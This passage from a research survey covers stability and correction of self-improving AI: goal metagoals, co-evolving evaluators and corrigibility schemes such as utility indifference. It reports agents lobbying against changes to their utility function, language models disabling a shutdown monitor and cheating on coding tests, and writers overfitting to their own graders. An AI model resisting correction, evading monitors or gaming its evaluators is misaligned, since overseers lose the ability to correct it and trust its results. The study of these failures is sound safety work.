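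This stability doesn't guarantee that the system keeps its original goals. In the table, an agent that cares only about speed and one that cares only about accuracy end up with the same weight, so the rule has erased the designer's choice. If $F$ were a contraction on goals, the system's starting goals would make no difference in the long run.

The metagoal doesn't make $F$ a contraction, though. Consider two agents with weights of 20 and 70, each of which raises its weight by 8, then 4, then 2, and so on. Their changes shrink as required, and they finish near 36 and 86, but they remain 50 points apart throughout. The metagoal limits successive changes within one system, but the theorem requires the distance between two systems to shrink. Goertzel's argument assumes that the metagoal also reduces this distance. The paper describes its proofs as rough sketches, and this step needs a fuller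 argument.

Another problem is that Goertzel expects random influences to keep disturbing the goals, so the changes settle at a small size instead of vanishing. Suppose each change is half the previous one plus 0.1 points of disturbance. The changes settle at 0.2 points, and after 200 intervals they add up to about 40 points if they all go in the same direction, or typically about 3 if their directions are random. Goertzel thinks the stabilising pressure will prevent unbounded drift, but the rule compares each change only with the previous one. A system that also compared its present goals with a saved copy of the original ones would detect the 40-point drift.

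More flexible versions let the system change the metagoal and even the metric. Each comparison still uses one metric for both changes, so they remain on a common scale. The changes to the metagoal and the metric must also shrink. But if the metric stops counting some aspect of the goals, such as honesty, the system can lose its honesty without recording any change. Goertzel lists a misleading metric among seven ways the argument can fail. Others include a metagoal that is too weak, rare events that cause large changes, and self-modifications that gradually bypass the metagoal.

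*Moderated goal evolution* sets a target for how much a system's goals may plausibly vary over an interval, rather than aiming for stability. The gap between the system's estimated variation and that target should shrink. If the target is 5 points and the estimate is 13, the gap is 8, and halving it each time brings the variation to 9, 7 and then 6. Taken literally, the rule would also require a system whose goals vary by only 1 point to let them vary more, by 3 and then 4.

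Goertzel also gives a version with a speed limit, $d(G(t+N),G(t))\le k$. It uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for a continuous rule that maps a compact (suitably bounded) and convex set into itself. Convex means that a mixture of two possible system states is also a possible state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is unique or that repeating the rule will lead to it, so the system has to search for one, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself. This would take far more computing power than step-by-step shrinkage, but Goertzel suggests that it would also give the system a reason to remain simple enough to understand itself. A speed limit alone still allows goals to move a long way over time. At 2 points per interval, they can move 100 points in 50 intervals.

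A 2026 follow-up, Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back*, adds the missing pull towards the intended goals. Goertzel asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI's goal. Most current systems would carry on without it, but a system that truly "possesses" the goal would restore it from its memories, habits and links to action. In this view, neither this regrowth nor a checkpoint for deliberate changes is enough alone. A checkpoint doesn't stop forgetting or unnoticed corruption, and one approved change could be too large for the system to recover from.

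Drift then stays bounded only if repair keeps up with disruption. Suppose each round moves the system 3 units away from securely holding its goal, and repair then removes half of the total distance. The distance after repair approaches 3 units but never exceeds it. If repair instead removes only 2 units per round, the distance grows by 1 unit each time, even though no single change looks alarming. Goertzel therefore wants the checkpoint to measure the system's condition before each change, because a modification that is safe for a healthy system may be too much for one that hasn't yet recovered from the previous change.

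This can be tested on existing software. Researchers could copy an agent, delete its goal or some of the supporting memories, and measure whether the goal returns and how long it takes. They could also check whether those measurements predict recovery from other kinds of damage. Goertzel has announced such experiments on his own group's agents but reports no results in the post, so it isn't yet known whether any of these systems meets the conditions.

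### Hibbard's simulations and self-modelling agents

Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines AI behaviour by equations so that people can study it before a system exists. In his decision support system, designers first build a model of the world from recorded observations. They then place a proposed agent in this simulated world, let it choose its actions, and use visualisations to explore the resulting futures. If they find a danger, they change the design and run the simulation again.

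The simulation is meant to show which outcomes the agent would regard as good by its own utility function, so it doesn't have to predict the real future accurately. But it must include the opportunity that makes the design dangerous. For the chess program with the reset bug, a simulation that included the text interface could show the program entering the reset command, and the designers could fix the bug before the program played a real game. If the simulation left out the text interface, the designers would see only good chess.

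Building the model raises a safety problem of its own, because a powerful learning system might take unwanted actions to improve its results. Hibbard restricts the task to a calculation about a fixed record. Given a history $h$, the system looks for the program $q$ that maximises

$$P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|},$$

where $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce the history, and $|q|$ is its length in bits. Shorter programs therefore have an advantage. Suppose a 20-bit program reproduces the history exactly, which gives it a score of $2^{-20}$. A 12-bit program that produces the history with a probability of 1/16 has a score of $2^{-16}$, which is 16 times higher.

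The calculation is finite because no program longer than 20 bits can beat the exact copy, even if it produces the history with certainty. That leaves about two million programs to check. Hibbard limits them to finite memory because there is no general way to tell whether an unrestricted program will stop. The method shows that a safe calculation exists in principle. For a realistic history of billions of bits, checking every program would be infeasible, and any practical shortcut would need its own safety argument.

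Hibbard acknowledges that running the simulation also carries risks. The simulated agent needs real computing power, and its outputs reach real people. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that its world is simulated. The inspection covers only the tested design, so if the agent later rewrites itself, the designers have to inspect the new version or rely on an argument that it will keep its goals.

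Hibbard's *self-modelling agents* are meant for systems that learn and change after they are built. The usual equations for a rational agent require it to calculate the value of every possible future, which no real computer can do. A self-modelling agent instead uses the value it obtained after past actions to learn a model that predicts the value of new ones. This model includes its own limited computation, so if the agent did better after getting more memory or a faster algorithm, it can learn that such improvements are valuable and choose them again, without needing a proof.

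Learning from past values makes tampering possible again, because an agent that once got a high value by corrupting the source of its rewards may learn to do so again. Hibbard adds a condition intended to exclude such actions. It compares the values calculated with the standards learned before and after an action, so that the action can't gain credit just by changing the standard. Testing a new version with the old evaluator follows the same logic. The condition protects against changes to the standard that the agent causes, but not against a standard that was wrong from the beginning.

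### What the guarantees cost

Because the Gödel machine only makes rewrites it can prove useful, it misses improvements when its axioms are too weak to prove them or it runs out of time. Schmidhuber answers that if there is no proof, "humans cannot do much either". The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good counterexample, since it improved a great deal by testing edits that nobody had proved useful. A machine that waited for proof would probably have made no progress.

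GOLEM could have accepted those edits, but its safety depends on estimated probabilities, and a more extensive search can find more harmful programs that those estimates miss. Suppose the Predictor fails to recognise 1% of harmful programs. If the Searcher finds 100 harmful programs that look attractive, about one will get past the Predictor, and if it finds 10,000, about 100 will. A better Searcher makes the system less safe unless the Predictor improves too. Goertzel's design lets both improve, but nothing in it ensures that the Predictor keeps up with the Searcher.

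The drawbacks of metagoals are harder to state because they depend on untested assumptions: that the metric captures what matters, that the stabilising pressure exceeds the disturbances, and that the system doesn't find a way around its own metagoal. The metagoal also uses effort that could go into the system's task. More repair time between changes slows improvement, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to shorten that time.

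Hibbard's simulations need the most human attention. If an automated loop proposes a thousand designs a week and a team can study ten, the team will see 1% of them. The team could inspect only the proposals that change the agent's goals or the parts that control self-modification, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them. GOLEM's fixed parts would be easier to study this way, since the Goal Evaluator, the Tester and the Metaprogram don't change from one proposal to the next. A mistake in any of them would affect every change that follows.

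## The case for revising the evaluator between rounds

Some researchers who build self-improving LLM agents make a more practical objection to fixed evaluators, which is that an evaluator that can judge the agents at the start of a search often can't judge the better agents found later. They therefore keep the evaluator fixed within a round and replace it between rounds.

### Why a fixed evaluator goes stale

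Alex Iacob, a doctoral student, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that the quality of the test limits how far a self-modifying agent can improve. Once every strong candidate gets full marks, the scores can't be used to choose between them. In a control run for *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a paper-writing agent worked under an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so no further edit to the agent could raise its score. Human reviewers had accepted only half of the papers in the matching human sample.

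Scores become less informative well before they reach the maximum. As a model's answers become close in quality, an evaluator is useful for training only if it can still tell them apart, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026). *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the same problem for rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. When most answers meet every criterion, the model may start to learn superficial tricks that satisfy the list without improving the answers.

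Other tasks have never had an automatic test. No script can determine whether a new scientific paper is sound, so a learned judge has to score the papers an agent writes. A benchmark of human papers with known decisions can show whether that judge agrees with people, but it can't score new papers.

Learned judges have biases, and a stronger agent finds more of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much of this to distribution shift: optimisation moves the agent's outputs away from the kind on which the evaluator was reliable. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, express the problem as a formula. Let $\theta$ be the editable part of the agent that solves tasks and $\phi$ that of the grader $G_\phi$. Let $q^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of outcome $y$ on task $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ measure the grader's error. The best grader is then

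$$\phi^*(\theta)\in\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(G_\phi(x,y),\,q^*(x,y)\big)\right].$$

The solver produces the outcomes $y$, so the best grader depends on $\theta$ and changes whenever the solver does. Suppose a grader catches 95% of crude errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of a weak solver's errors are crude, the grader catches about 90% of all its errors. A stronger solver makes fewer errors, but if only 20% of them are crude, the same grader catches 51% of them.

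The true quality $q^*$ does not depend on $\theta$, so in this formula the goal stays the same while the best available stand-in for it changes. A revision that changed the goal itself would need a different defence.

DUET revises the solver's prompt and the grader's prompt in alternate rounds. On a benchmark of financial questions, the solver's score rose from 92.8% to 96.5%, while two existing methods that kept the initial grader reached 94.0% and 94.4%. The grader's agreement with reference preferences rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. Agreement reached only 68.8% when the solver stayed fixed, which suggests that new outputs from an improving solver reveal the grader's weaknesses.

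Gao and colleagues also ran their own solver updates against each benchmark's official evaluator, which they kept fixed:

| Benchmark | Evolving grader | Fixed official evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Customer service | 89.4% | 86.1% |
| Professional spreadsheet work | 52.2% | 54.9% |
| Spreadsheet editing | 84.7% | 84.7% |

With three runs per figure, the two do about equally well. The evolving grader started from an empty prompt and trained without reference answers, although a labelled validation set was used to choose which version to keep. So revising the grader seems most valuable when nobody has a good evaluator to start with.

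Changing both agents in every round gave worse results on the financial questions, 95.4% for the solver and 70.1% for the grader. Gao and colleagues point out that alternation makes it clearer which change had which effect. But DUET doesn't separate the effects completely, because its update program also uses the change in a task's score since an earlier visit, and the grader may have changed in the meantime.

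The idea has precursors in model training. Gao and colleagues recount that the self-rewarding language models of 2024 learned from their own judgments of their answers. In their account, a successor, Meta-Rewarding, also trained the model to judge better by comparing its judgments with one another. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, reports that Meta-Rewarding's judge of judgments gradually came to favour high scores. Several later designs check each new evaluator against something outside the loop.

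### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree search but expands each node into a workspace that holds several agents, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits the workspace. One edit can change the writer, the reviewer, the code they share or the meta-agent itself. The search for better writers therefore also produces new reviewers, which become candidates to replace the evaluator.

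At the start of a round, the system freezes one reviewer, which scores every writer until the next checkpoint. The reviewers in other workspaces keep changing, but this doesn't affect any writer's score. In the standard set-up, the search creates a new agent whenever the number of agents in the tree is at most $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of evaluations so far. After 1,000 evaluations, that allows about 63 agents.

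At a checkpoint, the system compares the current reviewer with the challengers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of 100 human papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. An evaluator $e$ with $S$ right answers and $F$ wrong ones receives the score

$$\mathrm{BB}(e)=I^{-1}_{0.05}(1+S,\,1+F),$$

which is the 5% quantile of a Beta distribution. If all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, the evaluator's true accuracy has a 95% chance of being above this value.

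The caution matters most for challengers with few results. A current reviewer that is right on 80 of 100 papers scores about 0.73. A challenger that is right on 5 out of 5 scores only 0.61, so the system keeps the current reviewer. A challenger that is right on 90 of 100 scores about 0.84 and replaces the current reviewer. In a tie, the current reviewer stays. The scores a reviewer gave to writers don't count in the comparison, so a reviewer can't win its place by giving high scores to the writer in its own workspace.

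After an evaluator is replaced, the system erases every score that depended on it. Each record lists the evaluators that influenced it, so the system can erase selectively. Suppose a coding agent has 12 results from a test suite and 18 verdicts from an AI code reviewer. When the reviewer changes, the system keeps the 12 test results and erases the 18 verdicts. The agent stays in the tree, and the new reviewer judges it only when the search returns to it. Because each round contains only scores from its own evaluator, the theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine applies within a round, but not across rounds, since the objective changes.

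In the control run without erasure, rankings barely moved. As outdated scores accumulated, replacements stopped and the search kept returning to the same agents. The reviewer from that run was right on 92.9% of its anchor cases, compared with 95.0% for the reviewer from the run with erasure, and both figures are uncertain by about 10 points. Erasure clearly redirects the search, but this experiment doesn't establish that it leads to better reviewers.

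Replacing the evaluator can erase scores that the search then has to collect again. The system therefore allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, doubling each time. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint comes at 8,192. Even if a replacement at every checkpoint erased everything, the search would have to redo at most $1+2+4+\dots+8192=16{,}383$ evaluations. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the same worst case would be about 750,000. Doubling keeps the extra work below twice the evaluation budget, whereas with evenly spaced checkpoints it grows with the square of the budget. Doubling also keeps later evaluators in place for longer, which is an advantage if they are better.

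### How much accuracy a replacement can cost

If the system knew each evaluator's exact accuracy on the anchor, every replacement would raise that accuracy. With 100 equally weighted cases, each replacement would judge at least one more case correctly than its predecessor, so there could be at most 100 replacements. In practice the system has only estimates. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the exact accuracy, a replacement judged on an unchanged anchor can lower accuracy by at most $2\eta$, which is the part of the earlier bound that comes from estimation error.

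Suppose $\eta$ is 3 points. The current evaluator's accuracy is 80%, but its estimated accuracy is 77%. A challenger's accuracy is 75%, but its estimated accuracy is 78%. The challenger wins, and accuracy falls by 5 points. The fall can't exceed 6 points, because the current evaluator's estimate can be at most 3 points too low and the challenger's at most 3 points too high.

This bound covers a single checkpoint. Whether losses add up over many checkpoints depends on whether the estimates change in between. If each evaluator's estimate stays the same, each winner must have a higher estimate than the one before, so the last winner's estimate is higher than the first evaluator's. The first evaluator's estimate was at most 3 points too low and the last winner's is at most 3 points too high, so the whole series loses no more than 6 points of accuracy, however long it is.

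If the system instead made fresh estimates at every checkpoint, chance could work against the current evaluator each time, and five replacements could lose up to 30 points. The actual search falls between these cases. It adds new anchor results to the old ones, so estimates can change, but their errors should shrink as results accumulate.

All of these bounds concern accuracy on the anchor. None of them limits the errors an evaluator makes on the agents' new work.

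### Results in coding, paper writing and proofs

The baseline in these experiments combines the editable agents of *Hyperagents* with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and keeps its evaluators fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports one main search per system in each domain, so the results don't show how much outcomes vary between searches.

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks from 91 code repositories. The researchers used 57 tasks to guide the search and kept 28 for the final test, with no repository in more than one group. The benchmark's own tests already served as an evaluator for the coder, and the AI code reviewer added a second signal. With the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, the coder from the Red Queen search solved 23 of the 28 final tasks (82.1%), the baseline coder solved 21 (75.0%), and the model in a standard harness solved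 68.8%. At high effort, the Red Queen coder's lead over the baseline coder shrank to one task. The Red Queen search used 587 million tokens before it found its best coder, compared with 429 million for the baseline.

For paper writing, each system wrote 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and four AI reviewers judged them:

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Co-evolved writer, similar search cost | Co-evolved writer, longer search |
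|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Hyperagents' | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Baseline's | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen's own | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Mean acceptance | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The search that produced the 40.5% used about five times as many tokens as the baseline, so 38.8% is the fairer comparison with 21.8%. One of the four reviewers comes from the system under test. Without it, the means are 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%, so most of the advantage remains. All four reviewers prefer both co-evolved writers to the baseline, although they differ widely on how many papers deserve acceptance. But the reviewers and writers all ran on GPT-5.5, so the reviewers may share the writers' preferences. No human expert read the papers, so the result shows only that co-evolved writers are better at persuading AI reviewers. They may also be better assistants to scientists, but testing that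 would require human readers.

The proof experiment shows more clearly what happens when a system helps to mark its own work. Each prover wrote proofs for 20 Olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked them out of 7. The hand-built prover checks and refines its proofs using a procedure that people designed.

| Prover | Mean score | Mean without the Red Queen grader | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
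| Hand-built | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Baseline | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Co-evolved, longer search | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The co-evolved prover has the highest mean score, but its lead over the hand-built one disappears when the grader that evolved alongside it is excluded. That grader gave full credit to 60% of the co-evolved prover's proofs, while the other two gave it to 40% and 45%. All three gave full credit to 55% of the hand-built prover's proofs. The co-evolved prover may have learned to write proofs that its own grader overrates. The grader may also be right, since during the search it learned to give credit for terse but valid proofs, in line with human marks. The published scores fit both explanations. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.4, so the order of the top two is also uncertain.

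A separate experiment removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The complete version's prover scored 3.60, compared with 3.05 for a version that allowed prover and grader code to evolve but kept the search's evaluator fixed, and 2.64 for a version without evaluator replacement. The intervals around these scores all overlap. The University of Cambridge announcement describes the work as preliminary, which is a reasonable way to read the proof results.

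### Reviewers that passed the check and missed the failures

Because DeepSWE has its own tests, the researchers could compare the verdicts each code reviewer gave during the search with the test results. The six reviewers used between the first and the last each accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests and 89% to 100% of those that passed, so their verdicts were almost useless for guiding the search.

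The last reviewer was the only one that separated good patches from bad, and it had the highest score on the anchor. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for its predecessors, but it also accepted only 47% of the passing ones, compared with 89%. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of patch was 64%, compared with 52% for its predecessors and 50% for random guessing.

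The replacement rule can let a poor reviewer replace a worse one because it requires only that a challenger beat the current reviewer. *EvoRS* (2026) gives another reason a winning reviewer may be poor, citing evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of cases doesn't ensure a useful signal on the new answers a changing model produces.

The timing weakens the case for the DeepSWE result in particular. The search created its best coder after only three of the eleven replacements, when one of the lenient reviewers was still in place, so that reviewer's verdicts can hardly explain why the coder was better. Co-evolution might have helped in another way, because an edit meant to improve the reviewer could also have improved the coder. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% altered shared code or both roles. The two-task lead may also have been luck.

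A replacement evaluator does not always raise the standard. On Polyglot, each of the three promoted code reviewers had a narrower definition of failure than the one it replaced, although Iacob expects the evaluation to get harder as the agent gets better. The first reviewer included the rule "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass." The third counted a defect only if it was visible in the proposed change alone. Each reviewer replaced its predecessor because it matched the human verdicts in the anchor better. The co-evolved coder then passed 71.7% of 166 test tasks and the baseline passed 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

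The researchers did make one reviewer stricter on purpose. The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of human papers but 64% to 86% of the AI-written papers in the panel test, a sign that it favoured machine-written text. To correct this, the Red Queen system collects the AI papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score then becomes

$$Q_P(e)=\tfrac12\,p_+ +\tfrac14\,p_- +\tfrac14\,r_P,$$

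where $p_+$ is its accuracy on good human papers, $p_-$ its accuracy on bad ones and $r_P$ the share of the collected AI papers it rejects. Suppose one reviewer has values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.6, 0.95 and 0.8. The first is slightly more accurate on human papers, but the second wins by 0.74 to 0.63.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the two co-evolved writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the system's best reviewer before the change and 88% for the baseline's best reviewer. Equal acceptance rates would be right if the two groups of papers were equally good, but nobody had established that. The formula treats every collected AI paper as deserving rejection, including any that were good. This intervention changes the criterion, so the accuracy bound must include the extra term for a moving criterion.

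### Small anchors and missing anchors

Many organisations don't have 100 cases with trustworthy answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, start with ten. Their system, Double Ratchet, builds an evaluation metric from small detectors, each looking for one kind of defect. A search adds, revises and removes detectors so that the metric agrees with the ten reference items. Ten items give little evidence of a metric's accuracy. Under the Red Queen system's rule, even ten right answers out of ten would score only 0.76. Double Ratchet also uses agreement among detectors on unlabelled outputs, and it checks the resulting metric on a hidden anchor that the search never reads.

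Since no good metric exists for comparison, Zhang and colleagues test their evolved metric by measuring how much it helps an agent improve. They first let an agent improve its skills using correct answers or the best available rubric, then repeat the process with the evolved metric. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88% to 110% of the gain from the first run on unseen tasks. If correct answers raised a score from 50 to 60, the evolved metric would raise it to between 58.8 and 61.

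Removing the anchor-based safeguards caused the metric to collapse into a detector that found nothing useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns about this outcome, in which agent and evaluator adapt to each other and settle on shared shortcuts. The anchor alone wasn't enough either. In report writing, the evolved skills came to exploit the rubric, and an independent judge caught it. Adding one detector repaired the metric, and another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs it could decide. The independent judge resembles the fixed parts of GOLEM, but its role is to catch failures rather than direct every step.

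Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, go further and revise the evaluator without any labelled anchor. Their evaluator uses tools to inspect the agent's work, for instance by reading the cells of a spreadsheet instead of only its headings. When the system proposes a new evaluator, a separate reviewer compares the new and old evaluators' reports on the same outputs twice, with the order swapped the second time. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its report both times. The task requirements and the reviewer's instructions stay fixed.

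They tested this on 600 office workflow tasks and 97 banking tasks, and compared it with a version of the Red Queen system that they had adapted to work without its anchor:

| Method | Office workflows | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, no outside feedback | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, no anchor | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| Verify by Doing, fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Verify by Doing, evolving evaluator | 37.0% | 49.5% |
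| Search that sees the benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Revising the evaluator added 1.6 points on the workflows and 2.4 on the banking tasks. Access to the true scores added another 5.6 and 6.9 points. The last row is a generous comparison, because that search chose its outputs using the same scores later used to judge them. The adapted Red Queen system also had only three rounds per task, far fewer than its designers intended. Still, Lin and colleagues found that revising an evaluator without labels helped modestly, and that reliable feedback could improve results a good deal more.

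Even a large anchor passes on its faults, and the paper decisions and proof grades that the Red Queen system relies on are imperfect. If the human reviewers behind an anchor had favoured fashionable topics, the system would promote AI reviewers that favour them too, and each replacement could match the bias more closely. Even an accurate anchor holds evaluators to the distinctions its cases already contain. Iacob and colleagues would therefore use the anchor as a guardrail rather than a target and add richer objectives. People would still have to choose those objectives, and the anchor can't test whether they chose well.

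## The case for keeping the utility function open to human correction

People who choose an objective for an AI system will probably get part of it wrong, and they may notice only once the system is running. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons to change an agent's goal later: the designer may have specified it badly, the agent may have learned something other than what the designer specified, or people may have changed their minds. If nobody can change the utility function, all such mistakes are permanent. An agent that preserves its goals makes this worse, because it will protect a flawed function as carefully as a good one.

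### Why a goal-preserving agent resists repair

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) describes an agent that runs a car factory. Its utility function gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. The people around it later decide they want no more petrol cars and change the value of a petrol car to −2. At each step the agent can build 10 cars of either kind, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources lobbying against the change.

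Take a run of three steps without discounting, in which the people plan to make the change after step 1. Suppose that one step of lobbying would stop them for good. A realistic agent, which judges the future by its present function, compares these two options:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total by the original function | Steps 2 and 3 by the corrected function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the change | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
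| Lobby and block it | 18 | 20 | 20 | 58 | −40 |

The agent would lose 18 points by allowing the correction, so it lobbies against it. Explaining the mistake to the agent doesn't help, because its utility function still counts petrol cars even if it knows that its designers now want electric ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agents they otherwise recommend will resist attempts to change the initial utility function if the designers specified it incorrectly.

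In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentive to resist. Such an agent should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the problem. It should also ensure that people can still correct any new agents it builds and any later versions of itself.

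Hudson uses a narrower definition that is easier to check. A goal is corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions even if it knew its goal would survive every official update. The factory agent fails this test. It would build 10 petrol cars in step 1 if it knew its goal was safe, but it builds 9 and lobbies because its goal is at risk.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for lobbying or deception would still benefit from influencing people, so it would have a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. Designers could instead let the agent score as well under the corrected function as under the old one. In Holtman's simulations, the agent stopped lobbying when an electric car was worth exactly 2 points after the change. At 1.5 points it lobbied to delay the change, and at 2.5 it lobbied to bring it forward. The designer would have to know the right number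 before starting the agent, and if people chose it later, the agent could lobby them about that too.

### A term that cancels the loss

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the change happens. Let $u$ be the old utility function and $v$ the new one. After the change, the agent maximises

$$v-\mathbb{E}[v\mid u\to v]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid u\to u],$$

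plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The first expectation is what the agent expects to earn under $v$ now that the change has gone through. The second is what it would have expected to earn under $u$ if the change had failed. To give the second a definite meaning, Armstrong sends the instruction through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

In the factory, the agent expects to earn 20 points from two steps of electric cars under the new function, but it would have earned 40 from two steps of petrol cars under the old one. The balancing amount is $-20+40=20$, and the total for accepting the change is $20+20+20=60$, which is what the agent would have earned if nobody had planned a change. Lobbying now gives $18+40=58$, so lobbying only wastes a car. After the change, the balancing amount is a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the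 agent builds electric cars.

The agent also has no reason to seek a function that awards more points. If the people set the value of an electric car at 1,000 points, the agent would expect to earn 20,000 under the new function, but the formula would subtract all 20,000 and the total would still be 60. Armstrong adds that the agent is indifferent only to changes that its program prescribes. It would still resist someone who tried to change its function in another way.

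Soares and colleagues applied a similar term to a shutdown button. They proved that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't accept even a small loss to make a press more or less likely. They also found two serious faults.

The first concerns the agents it builds. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take slightly more effort. The agent won't make that effort, however much damage the machinery could do after the button is pressed, because the balancing term offsets the utility it would lose from the damage. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore lists wanting to keep the switch working as a separate requirement from not wanting to prevent or cause its use.

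The second fault is an incentive to press the button after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5 points. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the term gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses it. An agent that can't reach the button might instead do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

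### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, develops the balancing term into a design that lets people improve a function repeatedly. The agent has two reward functions. The *payload* function describes what people currently want, and authorised people can replace it through an input terminal. The *container* function stays the same throughout the agent's life. It tells the agent to follow whichever payload function people uploaded last, and it adds a balancing amount whenever the payload changes:

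$$R=r_{\text{new}}+V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ is the reward for the current step under the new payload. $V_{\text{old}}$ is the total reward the agent would expect from this point if it followed the old payload forever, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is the same total for the new payload. In the factory, the agent earns 20 in step 1, $10+40-20=30$ in step 2 and 10 in step 3, again totalling 60. Without the balancing amount, the agent would be hedonistic about its payload, and its best plan would be to manipulate people into uploading one that gave enormous rewards.

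Holtman proves two properties of this design. At every step, the agent acts exactly like one that will follow the current payload forever. It is also indifferent to who or what controls future uploads, provided that the signals inside its computer affect the outside world only through its own actions. In simulations of 25 steps, people changed the payload after step 6 if the agent left them alone. An agent without the layer lobbied to delay the change, and if its lobbying was powerful enough, the change never happened. The agent with the layer never lobbied, however powerful its lobbying would have been. These simulated agents could predict their world perfectly, so the results show which incentives the design creates but give little evidence of how a system that had learned its world imperfectly would behave.

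Some incentive to lobby remains. In a second simulation, people would disable the factory's petrol machinery if it kept building petrol cars after the change. The agent with the layer switched to electric cars, so this never happened. But to calculate $V_{\text{old}}$, the agent had to model a future in which it ignored the change and people attacked the factory. Lobbying could delay this hypothetical attack and so increase the balancing amount. At intermediate levels of lobbying power, the agent therefore lobbied people to delay an attack that was never going to happen. At higher levels, the incentive disappeared.

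Holtman calls another side effect "bureaucratic blindness". The agent knows a change is coming but plans as if it weren't. In one simulation, just before the change, it stopped production to build extra petrol machinery that it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric production line because it was still following the petrol payload. The line broke a few steps after the change, leaving the agent with nothing useful to do. A penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars restored the maintenance, but a designer who relies on such penalties has to foresee which abilities people will want later.

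The agent might also take the terminal apart for parts, or build other agents that ignore it. In the earlier paper, Holtman reports that the design meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button, including the one about new agents. The later paper nevertheless describes the mathematics of controlling such agents as largely unsolved. A terminal also can't help if the first sign of a flaw is a catastrophe.

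Hudson instead proposes that the designer give the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost, then reward each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. In the factory, building 10 petrol cars and refusing the change is worth 60, and lobbying is worth 58. Under this scheme, building the cars and accepting is worth 60 plus the bonus, so that becomes the agent's best choice. The agent chooses each action for its immediate reward, which already includes a prediction of the long-term result, so it has no further reason to protect its goal.

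Hudson tested a version of this on three language models by describing the goal in their prompts. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in only 1% of cases but still cheated in 92%. The transformation made the models accept being shut down, but it did not improve the goal they were pursuing.

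### Agents that would rather not learn

A designer could try to avoid replacing utility functions by building an agent that learns from people what to value. But if the agent acts on its current estimate of those values, it may have a reason to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may turn itself into one that doesn't learn. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of an agent that keeps gathering rocks and avoids the user, who could change its reward function.

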